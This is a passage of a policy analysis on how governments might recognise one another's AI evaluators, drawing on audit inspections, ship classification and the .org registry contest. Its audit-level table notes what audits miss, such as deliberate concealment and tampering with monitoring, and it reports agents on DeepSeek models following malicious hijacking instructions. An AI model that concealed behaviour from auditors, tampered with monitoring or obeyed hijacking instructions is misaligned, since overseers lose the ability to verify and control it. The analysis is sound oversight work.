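The closest thing governments have to a joint body for AI testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the ten-member network that ran the joint tests in which Kenya took part. According to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, the members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it after a meeting in San Diego at the end of 2025. Britain became its coordinator at the same time.

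The network's members exchange knowledge about testing and try to agree on good methods. The network has no power to certify a model or accredit an evaluator, and no member has to accept another's results.

Its joint tests are still useful preparation for accepting data. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise on whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. The institutes wanted both to learn about the models and to make the testing itself more consistent. When several institutes run the same test on the same model and get different answers, they have found a fault in the method and can fix it before any regulator depends on it. The later exercise in which automated scorers often disagreed with human reviewers was valuable for the same reason.

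The Australian account also shows that Australia drew on researchers outside its own institute, at five organisations that included a university institute and private security firms. A government that accepted Australia's results would be relying on those five as well, probably without having examined any of them. A recognition agreement for AI would therefore need a rule on subcontractors, like the EU's rule for notified bodies.

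The network could become stronger if members let one another inspect their institutes, as accreditors do. But a failed review, which is a professional problem for an accreditor, is a diplomatic one for a government institute, so the other members might prefer not to write down what they found.

### How much assurance would a treaty need?

A regulator that receives a foreign report needs to know how thorough the evaluation was. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in the AVERI-led paper by Brundage and colleagues are meant to show this. For each level, Brundage and colleagues describe how long an audit takes, what the auditor sees, and what could still go unnoticed. They say the costs are very uncertain.

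| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of a system and see some internal information | Deliberate concealment; staff not doing what the documents describe | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; safety documents, records and interviews across the company | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
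| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

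The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters a great deal across borders. A developer can change a product's filters, its tools, or how it divides requests between models without touching the main model, and it might do so only for customers in one country. An evaluator in Singapore could then be right about the version it tested while French hospitals use a different one. AAL-2 auditors would compare statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models to check that they match. France should ask for that check before it accepts anything more than that the evaluator is competent, and it should run the comparison on the version sold in France.

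Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. A state that has accepted a foreign finding would need to hear about the lapse as soon as the evaluator's own government does.

AAL-4 is for parties who expect each other to cheat. The paper's example is a US-China agreement to keep to baseline safety and security standards. A very suspicious government would not rely on AAL-3 for this, because a company working with its own government might tamper with the monitoring. At AAL-4, auditors would use logs that reveal any alteration, take apart samples of hardware to look for hidden changes, and reward employees who report undeclared computing power. Several teams would check the same facts without sharing tools or sources.

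Under the Common Criteria, states accept each other's low-level certificates and keep the most demanding evaluations for themselves. Rival states would instead need to share the most demanding evaluations. China would learn almost nothing from an AAL-1 report on an American company, because the auditor would have taken much of what the company said on trust. Brundage and colleagues expect that AAL-4 would need governments for legitimacy, enforcement and access to secret information, and perhaps auditors from several jurisdictions. The two sides would therefore be running an evaluator together rather than accepting each other's.

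That creates a problem of access, because export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing some of the information, and neither government would want the other's inspectors to copy a leading model. One possible answer is to let inspectors run tests on a protected computer that hides the model from them and the tests from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such software, according to Brundage and colleagues, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. A treaty that relied on AAL-4 in the next year or two would need technology that does not yet work at the necessary scale.

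### Certifying states instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation should certify whole jurisdictions. It would set minimum standards for how a state oversees civilian AI and examine whether the state's laws and regulators met them, but it would not examine the companies. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and might also stop exporting advanced chips to it.

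Aviation already works partly like this. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well states oversee their airlines. The US also makes its own assessments, and in 2021 it downgraded Mexico because of weaknesses in the Mexican regulator. For more than two years, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the US but not add new ones. The restriction applied even to airlines with good safety records, so all of them had a strong reason to demand a better regulator.

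Evaluators would benefit because nobody abroad would have to approve them one at a time. If Singapore's system passed, France could accept the evaluators that Singapore supervises. Only the home government, not the international body, would need to see a developer's secrets. There are also far fewer states with frontier developers than there are AI products.

The main objection is that certifying a whole state hides differences among its evaluators. A careless evaluator can work under a good regulator for years, as TÜV Rheinland did in Germany. Other states would also reject the work of an excellent evaluator if its own state were uncertified. Certifying both the state and the evaluator would address this, but it would bring back much of the work that the proposal saves.

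A powerful state would also be hard to fail. The US could restrict Mexican airlines with little harm to itself, but few countries could stop importing everything American companies make with American AI. Customs officers would have trouble identifying such goods, since they can't tell from a shipment of shoes which model planned the factory's schedule. A ban on AI services would be easier to enforce. Restrictions on chip exports would be easier still, because a few companies make the most advanced chips, but the countries that control those exports are also the ones the organisation would find hardest to fail.

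### What leaders signed in September and November 2026

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page appeal. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories at the launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the US, China, Britain and France were missing.

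The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks". They do not define "qualified" or say who would decide which evaluators qualify. They also ask governments to coordinate standards and make sure countries in every region have access to "trusted evaluation". Such access could mean helping Kenya build its own testing capacity, or only giving it reports from somebody else's institute.

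Finally, they ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain levels of capability. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is ambitious, because the agency sends its own inspectors into nuclear sites, while the proposed institution would only "enable" verification. The appeal has no legal force and does not set the capability levels.

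France hosted the next attempt on 9 November, and companies signed as well as states. The published lists of signatories differ. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI, and all the civil society groups. The Canadian list was marked as still being updated, so the three extra states may have signed late. All three had taken part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

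Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Google, Meta, China and the US had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussion.

The Paris text covers evaluators in more detail than the September appeal but is weaker in one respect. Developers commit to support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that now gives an evaluator four days with a model could argue that four days is its existing practice. The September signatories had asked for mandatory testing and sufficient access, but the developers' commitments contain neither phrase.

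Another passage commits the signatories to safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", with independent evaluation under those authorities' oversight. The word "recognized" allows a government to adopt another country's standard but doesn't require it to. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. It also notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

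Neither document creates an accreditor, approves an evaluator or obliges one state to accept another's findings. Stanciuc reported that the Paris signatories had not agreed on shared risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. Without shared limits, two governments could accept the same data on a model and still disagree about whether it is safe.

The signatories' most practical commitment in Paris was to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public collection that could include test protocols and results. They also want the international network to help make results easier to compare. If they do this well, a regulator in a small country could see how two institutes tested the same model and where their results differed. It would not see the findings on biological weapons or serious hacking,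 because those are sensitive, so it would still have to decide whether to take another government's word on the worst dangers.

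## What happens when states disagree about a body's standing?

A government that distrusts an evaluator can decline to recognise it, so that its findings have no official weight in that country, or block its work, for instance by forbidding developers to hand over models and records. Suppose an evaluator in Singapore wants to check an American company's referral-sorting model for hospitals in ten countries, including France. If France does not recognise the evaluator, French hospitals will need another evaluator's report, but hospitals in the other nine countries can still use this one. If the US forbids the company to show its training records to foreigners, all ten countries get an incomplete report.

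Governments refuse to work with an evaluator for several reasons. Secrecy law may cover the evaluator's files, especially if they describe how a model breaks into military software. A government may fear that a rival's testers will copy what they see. Sanctions can make it a crime to pay a body that everyone considers competent. A state may also reject a body because it does not recognize the body's home as a state. Some governments doubt that the evaluator is competent.

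Doubts about competence are the easiest of these objections to resolve, because the evaluator can take a test. Sanctions are harder, since a better test score won't lift them. Officials may not give their real reason for objecting, so an evaluator should ask what evidence would change their minds. If they can't name any, the objection is probably political.

### How the US got its inspectors into China

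The PCAOB inspects the auditors of companies listed in the US and works in more than 50 jurisdictions. It spent more than a decade trying to inspect such auditors in China, but according to its *FACT SHEET* (2022), the Chinese authorities had always obstructed it.

Das (2017), who had been the chief American negotiator, described the talks in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. A 2009 Chinese rule barred auditors from sending papers involving state secrets abroad without approval. The secrecy law was vague and covered "national economic and social development". An auditor in Shanghai could therefore break Chinese law by handing over its files and American law by withholding them.

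The US had good reason to want inspections, because more than 100 Chinese companies lost their US listings or had trading halted in 2011 and 2012 after claims of fraud and other violations. The two sides agreed to cooperate on enforcement in 2013, but talks on inspections stalled at the end of 2015. The PCAOB wanted to see the audits of Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's largest technology companies. Chinese regulators said other ministries would have to approve this, but were willing to open audits of less sensitive companies. Das also cites a report that inspectors saw Baidu's audit papers in 2016, but could not inspect them properly because the papers were heavily redacted and the inspectors had little access to the auditor's staff.

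In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which would ban US trading in a company's shares if a foreign government blocked inspections of its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years. The SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations* put the number of Chinese companies at risk of a ban at roughly 200, with a combined market value of $1 trillion to $2 trillion.

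In August 2022, China signed an agreement that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete audit papers and keep what it needed, and interview everyone involved in an audit.

The PCAOB then tested whether China would keep to these terms. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, where they inspected eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They deliberately chose the kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned enterprises. They also requested two transfers of documents, and the Chinese authorities delivered both on time. Yiu reported in the South China Morning Post that China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection. In December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its earlier finding that China was obstructing it.

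The inspectors found serious faults. Prentice and Price reported for Reuters that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their clients' accounts. The two firms had 40% of the market among US-listed companies that used auditors based in mainland China or Hong Kong. The PCAOB said it usually finds about as many faults in a firm's first inspection in any country, so the results do not show that Chinese auditors were unusually bad. The PCAOB's *All International Updates* records $7.9 million in fines for three China-based firms and four individuals in November 2023.

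The agreement has survived, but American officials remain suspicious. Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, reported in February that the PCAOB's new members would look into whether China was gaming the agreement. In July the PCAOB revoked a Hong Kong firm's registration over failings in six audits, according to Ho (2026), in *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January*. In October its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met Chinese regulators in Beijing, as China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reported. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) called this the first mainland visit by a PCAOB head since the agreement took effect, and added that the American side insisted it had not lowered its standards. Yicai's *证监会主席吴清与财政部副部长郭婷婷共同会见美国公众公司会计监督委员会主席洛戈泰斯* (2026), which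 gives the Chinese account, reports only that the two sides discussed continuing their cooperation.

The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* requires the board to consider at least once a year whether a foreign government is obstructing it. China may make cooperation harder again. On 30 November 2026 the US government warned companies about new Chinese rules, some of which block cooperation with foreign laws that China considers "improper", according to The Standard's *US warns recent Beijing rules make China 'riskier' for firms* (2026). In May China had urged people and organisations not to cooperate with an EU investigation of the Chinese company Nuctech. The warning was about business in general, but such rules could again leave an auditor unable to obey both countries' laws.

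The three terms of the 2022 agreement would suit AI well, because an evaluator can check each of them during a trial. OpenAI's arrangements with its embedded assessors would fail at least two, since OpenAI approves in advance what Transluce may see and limits which employees may talk freely to Apollo Research. But the US could also withhold something Chinese companies badly wanted, so a government without a large market could propose the same terms and be refused.

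### Whether the inspections improved audits

Some foreign governments let PCAOB inspectors in, while others, citing sovereignty, long refused. Researchers could use this difference to study the effect of inspections, which is hard to measure within the US because the PCAOB inspects all the relevant auditors there and started at about the same time as other reforms.

In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) studied auditors of foreign companies registered with the SEC, comparing those the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. He measured audit quality by how often auditors warned that a client might not survive, how often they reported serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls, and how much clients used accounting choices to make their profits look better.

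Auditors open to inspection issued more of both kinds of warning, and their clients manipulated profits less. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began. *Blind Spots*, a 2013 conference paper with a similar design, also found more warnings of both kinds after allowing for common economic differences between the companies.

Governments did not decide at random whether to admit inspectors, so something else may have changed in the countries that admitted them. The groups' earlier similarity makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The measures are also indirect. An auditor that expects an inspection may protect itself by issuing extra warnings about healthy companies, and those warnings would count as better auditing in the study. The study also doesn't show what would happen if inspectors came but saw only redacted files, as reportedly happened with Baidu.

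The improvement appeared in places with and without a local audit regulator, so a foreign inspector may be worth admitting even if a country already has its own. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the US but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. They found that an auditor's first inspection improved these companies' audits too, and by more than the threat of inspection did. A country that blocks a good inspector may therefore also harm companies and investors that have no connection with the dispute.

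### A Russian ship classifier and a Taiwanese accreditor

A classification society inspects a ship's hull and machinery and certifies that they meet the society's technical rules. Insurers and ports rely on these certificates. In March 2022, about two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the International Association of Classification Societies voted to end the membership of the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping. The association's members cover more than 90% of the world's cargo tonnage. It had not found that Russian surveyors had become worse at inspecting ships, but it is based in London and was therefore subject to British sanctions.

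The EU later closed its ports to most ships with the Russian certificate. But Russia still recognised its own classifier, and some ships found another classifier. After Western classifiers dropped the fleet of Sovcomflot, Russia's largest shipping company, India's classifier certified dozens of Sovcomflot ships managed from Dubai. India's classifier belongs to the association that had expelled Russia's.

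The association may have had no lawful alternative. But a shipowner can't tell from the membership list whether the Russian society is missing because it is incompetent or because it is under sanctions. An AI accreditor could avoid this confusion by keeping two entries for each evaluator. One would give its technical status and the date of its last review, and the other would record any legal bar on dealing with it. If governments later lifted the sanctions, they would know how old the technical evidence was.

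By contrast, the dispute over Taiwan's status has not kept its accreditor out of the international arrangements through which accreditors accept one another's work. Few governments recognise Taiwan as a state, and it is not a member of the UN, but the Taiwan Accreditation Foundation and China's national accreditor have both long taken part. This is possible because the members are accreditors rather than governments, and because the arrangements admit members from "economies" and list Taiwan as "Chinese Taipei". A German buyer can therefore rely on a Taiwanese laboratory's report without taking a view on who should govern Taiwan.

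Governments find this harder to arrange among themselves. The UN's civil aviation agency did not invite Taiwan to its 2016 assembly, although many international flights pass through airspace Taiwan controls. A similar problem could arise for the AI institution that world leaders proposed in September 2026, because they addressed their proposal to UN members. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the institution would want Taiwan's cooperation if it ever needed to check hardware, even though Taiwan could not join. It could let technical bodies join instead of states, as the accreditors do, but China might object more strongly if the institution could also restrict AI models.

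### What the US and China accept about AI

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the US rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Neither the US nor China signed that week's "Call for Control", Hindustan Times noted. A week later Trump signed the White House accord, which calls for outside auditors, so he seems to object to international authority over AI companies and not to audits themselves. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework for evaluation would be really hard to create before the US has a domestic one.

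China has its own evaluators. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, brings several institutions together as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. China does not belong to the ten-member network that runs joint tests. It requires developers to assess the safety of chatbots before offering them to the public. But the first of the 31 risks in the national standard for these assessments is content that violates "core socialist values", and an American regulator would learn little from a pass on that item.

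The US and China already test each other's models, though neither recognises the other's tests. In September 2025 CAISI, the US institute, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. CAISI did not need China's permission, because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. Chinese evaluators have more trouble testing closed American models, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer in mainland China.

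CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. That may help an American agency choose software, but it gives China an easy reason to dismiss the whole evaluation, including the part on malicious instructions. If the two governments wanted a common test, they would do better to leave out each country's political content.

### Twenty acceptances and two refusals

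Suppose that 20 states, including France, agree to accept one evaluator's findings, and that there are ten frontier developers, seven in the US, two in China and one in France. If the US and China forbid their developers to give foreigners unreleased models, the evaluator can examine only the French developer's models before release. It can still test the other developers' products once they are on sale, but by then people are using them, and it won't see the training records or the controls on agents inside the company.

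The 20 states could try to use access to their markets as leverage, as the US did with its stock exchanges. Suppose an American developer earns $40 billion a year, $10 billion of it from these states. If they ban models that their evaluator has not examined, and the US stays neutral, the developer has a strong reason to admit the evaluator. But if the US threatens to restrict the developer's business at home for admitting it, the developer may have to give up the $10 billion to protect the other $30 billion. It might lobby Washington for an exception, much as a trading ban gave Chinese companies a reason to want an agreement.

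The 20 acceptances would be more useful for the referral-sorting model, because the evaluator can learn most of what the hospitals need to know by testing the finished product on their letters. A selector should therefore ask which state controls the evidence an evaluator needs before counting the states that accept the evaluator.

David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, suggested to Jefferson Public Radio that a group of mid-sized countries could work with California to influence the largest AI companies. California would help a great deal because several of those companies have their headquarters there. But the state can't offer its partners much certainty, because a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law.

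Congress has not yet used this power. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three serious federal bills circulating in late 2026 would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's leaked draft proposal would have overridden some, though the company said it would rewrite that part.

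A federal law could also override only part of a state's system. It might keep California's audit rules but accept only evaluators with a federal licence, or accept California's evaluators but replace the standards they apply. An evaluator that lost its Californian designation this way would be as competent as before, so Congress could treat the state's assessment as evidence in a federal application and let the evaluator finish its current work. Otherwise, small evaluators may not want to pay for a Californian designation that could soon be worthless.

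### Designs for uneven recognition

States that won't recognise a common operator still have several ways to use one another's work.

| Design | What each state must accept | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several approvals | Only its own decision | Few evaluators satisfy everyone |
| Joint team | The other side's inspectors on site | Each side fears losing secrets |
| Neutral host | The host's security and staff | Some evidence cannot leave home |
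| Shared data, separate verdicts | A common test and honest reporting | Sensitive results stay private |

In a system of separate approvals, an evaluator applies to each government individually. Suppose there are 30 evaluators and three governments, and each government would approve 40% of the evaluators. If the governments' decisions were unrelated, all three would approve about two evaluators. If the governments are rivals, the number could easily be zero, because approval from Beijing might count against an evaluator in Washington. This design suits friendly states with different rules much better than the US and China.

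Joint teams have worked between former rivals. Since the early 1990s, Brazil and Argentina have run a common nuclear inspectorate in which inspectors from each country check the other's sites. *PCAOB Inspections of International Audit Firms* (2013) analysed 175 first inspections and 56 second ones, and found no significant difference in the rate of audit deficiencies between inspections the PCAOB carried out alone and those it carried out with a partner. So a partner does not necessarily make an inspection more lenient. But the countries involved had already agreed to inspections, and reading an auditor's files reveals less than watching a company train a frontier model.

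Hong Kong was hardly neutral, but it served as a host in 2022 because both sides could tolerate it. For AI, Singapore might be acceptable to more governments. A developer probably wouldn't send a closed model there, but it could let the host's staff query the model over a secure connection, so they would see its answers but not its inner workings. The US recently tightened limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. A host that ran Chinese models itself on American chips might therefore need an exemption.

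Sharing data but reaching separate verdicts, as OECD members already do for chemicals, requires the least of each state. If American and Chinese institutes both found that a model completes 12 of the same 100 hacking tasks, the US could allow its sale with monitoring and China could ban the model. Neither would have to recognise the other's institute.

This works best for models that anyone can download, because both institutes can check that they have the same file. With a closed model, a developer could give the foreign institute a safer version than the one it sells. The two governments could therefore start with downloadable models and ordinary software flaws, and decide later whether to attempt anything more secret. They would learn less about the most dangerous models, but at present they share no results.

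### Choosing the easiest approval

When several states approve evaluators, a developer can look for the most lenient one. Trying several could help a flawed model pass even if all the evaluators are honest and equally good. Suppose each of five approved evaluators has a 70% chance of catching a particular serious flaw, and their mistakes are unrelated. A developer that uses one evaluator has a 30% chance of getting a flawed model through. If it can try all five and publish only the best result, the chance rises to about 83%.

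Audits of Chinese companies show how hard it is to tell whether this is happening. George Botic, a PCAOB board member, said in September 2025 that about 70 companies from mainland China had listed in the US that year, and that most of them used auditors from outside China (PCAOB, *Financial Statement Auditors*). Some may have wanted to avoid auditors in China whose work the PCAOB had just criticised, and others may have wanted an auditor who would ask fewer questions. The PCAOB can also inspect the auditors outside China, so these companies' audits are still subject to its oversight, and Botic said it would look at them closely.

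A certificate from a country with weak rules is worth little to a developer while the US and the EU ignore it, so uneven recognition gives some protection against developers shopping for lenient approval. That protection shrinks as more states sign agreements to accept one another's findings. States should therefore agree on rules against such shopping before signing these agreements, because developers that already hold easy certificates will have a reason to resist the rules.

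When a ship moves from one classifier to another within their association, the new classifier must obtain the ship's record from the old one, and the owner must deal with overdue repairs before getting a full certificate. A similar rule for AI would help. It could require a developer to register each evaluation before it begins and pass earlier findings to the next evaluator. Mistaken findings would also be passed on, so the developer should be able to have a disputed point examined by a third evaluator that it does not choose.

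## How would a choice between candidates run in practice?

An authority that wants to appoint a single operator can learn from the 2002 competition to run .org, the internet domain used by many charities and campaign groups, because its public records are unusually full. Until the end of that year, the company VeriSign ran the registry, or master database, of .org names, as well as the much larger one for .com. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, wanted more competition, and VeriSign had agreed to give up .org. ICANN called for bids in May 2002.

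### Eleven bids for .org

ICANN's *Reassignment of .org Top-Level Domain* (2002) lists eleven criteria for choosing the operator. The first was stability, because .org held more than 2.7 million names. ICANN therefore wanted an operator that had already run a large registry. Other criteria covered price, competition, plans for the handover, responsiveness to non-commercial users, and support from holders of .org names. ICANN did not give the criteria numerical weights, and it expected to add considerations after comparing the bids.

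Eleven organisations applied, six of them non-profits. ICANN divided the assessment by expertise, according to its *Preliminary Staff Report on Evaluation of the Proposals for Reassignment* (2002). The consultancy Gartner and a team of university computing chiefs each judged the technical criteria, without knowing about each other. Volunteers from the NCDNHC, which represented non-commercial domain holders within ICANN, judged the criteria about users. ICANN kept the assessors' names secret until it published their reports, so that bidders could not lobby them.

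The community assessors weighted endorsements by their source. The NCDNHC (2002) treated one from a non-commercial organisation with a .org name as worth five from individuals or businesses. It marked down supporters who would gain money from a bid, including the Red Cross, and ignored about 100 form letters from one bidder's marketing partners. The Internet Society (ISOC), a non-profit, had collected more than 500 messages, mostly from its own members, and the assessors counted all the members' messages as one endorsement. To check the endorsements, they also wrote to about half a dozen organisations that the company NeuStar had listed as supporters. Only one replied, and it had never meant to endorse any bid. NCDNHC's *Supplemental Report* (2002) reprints the reply.

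The table shows seven of the bidders. The technical scores, from Gartner's *org Reassignment* (2002), are out of 5. The community assessors combined their three criteria in two ways, so each bidder has two grades.

| Bidder | Technical score | Support score | Community grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuStar | 3.86 | 6.8 | C and B |
| ISOC | 3.73 | 22.0 | B and A |
| Global Name Registry | 3.66 | 1.2 | B and B |
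| RegisterOrg | 3.56 | 0.8 | C and C |
| DotOrg Foundation | 3.51 | 6.0 | C and C |
| Unity Registry | 3.33 | 30.8 | A and A |
| IMS/ISC | 2.71 | 84.0 | B and B |

ICANN's staff considered only the five bidders for .org in Gartner's top group, then used the community grades to choose among them (ICANN's *Final Staff Evaluation Report on the Proposals for Reassignment*, 2002). This favoured ISOC and excluded Unity, the community assessors' clear first choice. Yet Gartner had told ICANN that seven bidders were fully capable of running .org (Gartner's *org Reassignment RFP Review*, 2002), presumably including Unity, which was in the second of Gartner's three groups.

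Gartner had chosen its own weights, but equal weights would have left the same five bidders on top. Unity lost because the staff required the winner to be among the technically strongest bidders, not just good enough. They did so because a failed handover could have disrupted millions of websites and email addresses. But bidders had not known in advance how technically strong they would need to be.

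In October the board chose ISOC by 11 votes to 1, with three abstentions, according to ICANN's *Special Meeting of the Board Minutes* (2002). The dissenter, Karl Auerbach, doubted that the directors of Public Interest Registry (PIR), the non-profit ISOC was creating to run .org, had the right business experience. Nobody had examined any bidder's finances. InternetNews' *New .Org Nominee an Old ICANN Face* quoted a source who pointed to a statement in ISOC's own bid that there was "substantial doubt" about whether ISOC could stay in business. ICANN's staff replied that PIR would be separate from ISOC and that no money would flow between them.

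### The sale that ICANN refused

In November 2019 ISOC agreed to sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion (Murphy, 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). PIR would become a for-profit company and take on $360 million of debt.

ICANN first said it "does not have the authority" to act, according to Silicon UK's *ICANN Halts .Org Sale To Private Equity Group*. But PIR's contract required ICANN's written approval for a change of control, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. ICANN's board refused approval on 30 April 2020, after five deadline extensions and about 30 briefings.

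ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) gives its reasons for refusing to approve the sale. The debt would benefit the buyers and ISOC, but not the people who used .org. Ethos said it planned to keep PIR for ten years, but was not bound to. It offered a council that could veto changes to PIR's policies on free expression and users' data, but PIR's board would have to approve the council's members. California's attorney general, who supervises ICANN because it is a Californian non-profit, had also urged ICANN to refuse.

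Ethos objected that the refusal set a dangerous precedent. Vint Cerf, who had chaired ICANN's board when it chose ISOC, had also favoured the sale, as ICANN acknowledged in its reply to him (Botterman (2020), in *Ethos/PIR decision*).

The 2002 assessors had scored a non-profit backed by ISOC. A buyer did not need to have any of the qualities they had looked for, so a sale could have immediately undone the result of the competition. The contract therefore has to include terms on ownership, which matter as much as the first choice. ICANN's staff had expected no money to pass between PIR and ISOC, but in 2018 PIR gave more than $48 million, about half of its revenue, to ISOC.

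The same could happen in AI, where OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its own assessors. An operator's contract should require the authority's consent to a sale, a conversion to for-profit status, a large loan or a new dominant funder. Any new owner should have to meet the original minimum conditions, and no developer whose models the operator tests should be allowed to buy it. These terms would make it harder for a company to raise money from investors, who like to know that they can sell, but that is probably a smaller problem than having to replace an operator that is no longer trusted.

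### Conditions that a high score cannot offset

Suppose a health ministry wants one operator to run a national body that tests AI for hospitals, including the referral-sorting model. It receives bids from a company, a public institute and a non-profit consortium of universities and patient groups.

The ministry first sets minimum conditions on competence and independence. To show competence, each candidate must find at least 15 of 20 planted flaws without many false alarms, and keep the test models contained. To show independence, a candidate must have no financial interest in whether hospitals buy the products it tests. The ministry should set these minimums in advance, so that a candidate's chance of passing doesn't depend on who else applies, as Unity's did.

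The company passes the competence test easily, but it fails on independence because it earns a commission whenever a hospital adopts one of the models. If independence were simply averaged with the other criteria, the company might still win. With 2 out of 10 for independence and 9 for each of four other criteria, it would average 7.6 and beat both rivals, even if each of them got 8 for independence. Gartner warned ICANN in 2002 that averaging several high scores can obscure a low one on a key requirement.

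The company could qualify by giving up its commissions before the deadline. If no candidate met the conditions, the ministry would have to reopen the competition or appoint someone for a narrower job. It should not relax the conditions for a favoured candidate after seeing the bids.

### How the weights pick the winner

The institute and the consortium both pass, so the ministry scores them on the other four criteria.

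| Criterion | Institute | Consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 9 | 7 |
| Accountability | 8 | 6 |
| Community backing | 5 | 9 |
| Governmental recognition | 6 | 5 |
| Total with equal weights | 7.0 | 6.75 |
| Total with 40% on community backing, 20% on each of the others | 6.6 | 7.2 |

On the same scores, the institute wins with equal weights and the consortium wins with the second set. The consortium takes the lead once community backing counts for more than about 29% of the total, with the other three criteria sharing the rest equally. An official who had seen the scores could therefore decide the winner by setting that weight at 25% or 30%, and could defend either figure.

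For this reason the ministry must fix and publish the weights before bids open. Candidates also need to know them to decide what to work on. If accountability counted for a lot, for example, the consortium might spend its last month before the deadline setting up an appeals process. In 2002 ICANN's published criteria were vague enough that bidders argued afterwards about what they meant. The community assessors gave some credit for charitable spending, and one bidder objected that ICANN's board had ruled this out. When ICANN later planned a competition for a few specialised domains, it proposed getting agreement on both the criteria and the evaluation method before calling for bids.

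The weights are a political choice, so a minister or legislature should set them, not the panel that scores the bids. There is a good case for a 40% weight here because there will be only one operator, as with a country's internet domain. Equal weights would be easier to defend if the ministry planned to approve several operators.

A lead of 0.25 with equal weights is also very small, since one more point for the consortium on any criterion would produce a tie. The ministry could announce beforehand that it will treat a gap of less than 0.3 as a tie and break it by a stated rule, such as choosing the candidate with the better result on the planted flaws.

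### What would justify each score

Each score needs evidence that someone outside the panel could check. In this invented case, it might look like this.

| Criterion | Evidence for the institute | Evidence for the consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 9: set up by statute, with 12 years of published tests that hospitals use | 7: members have good records, but the consortium is a year old |
| Accountability | 8: the national auditor can open its files, and it has published corrections | 6: members can dismiss the board, but outsiders cannot appeal |
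| Community backing | 5: hospitals support it, but patient groups had no say in its plans | 9: patient groups, doctors and hospitals helped write the plans and have promised test data |
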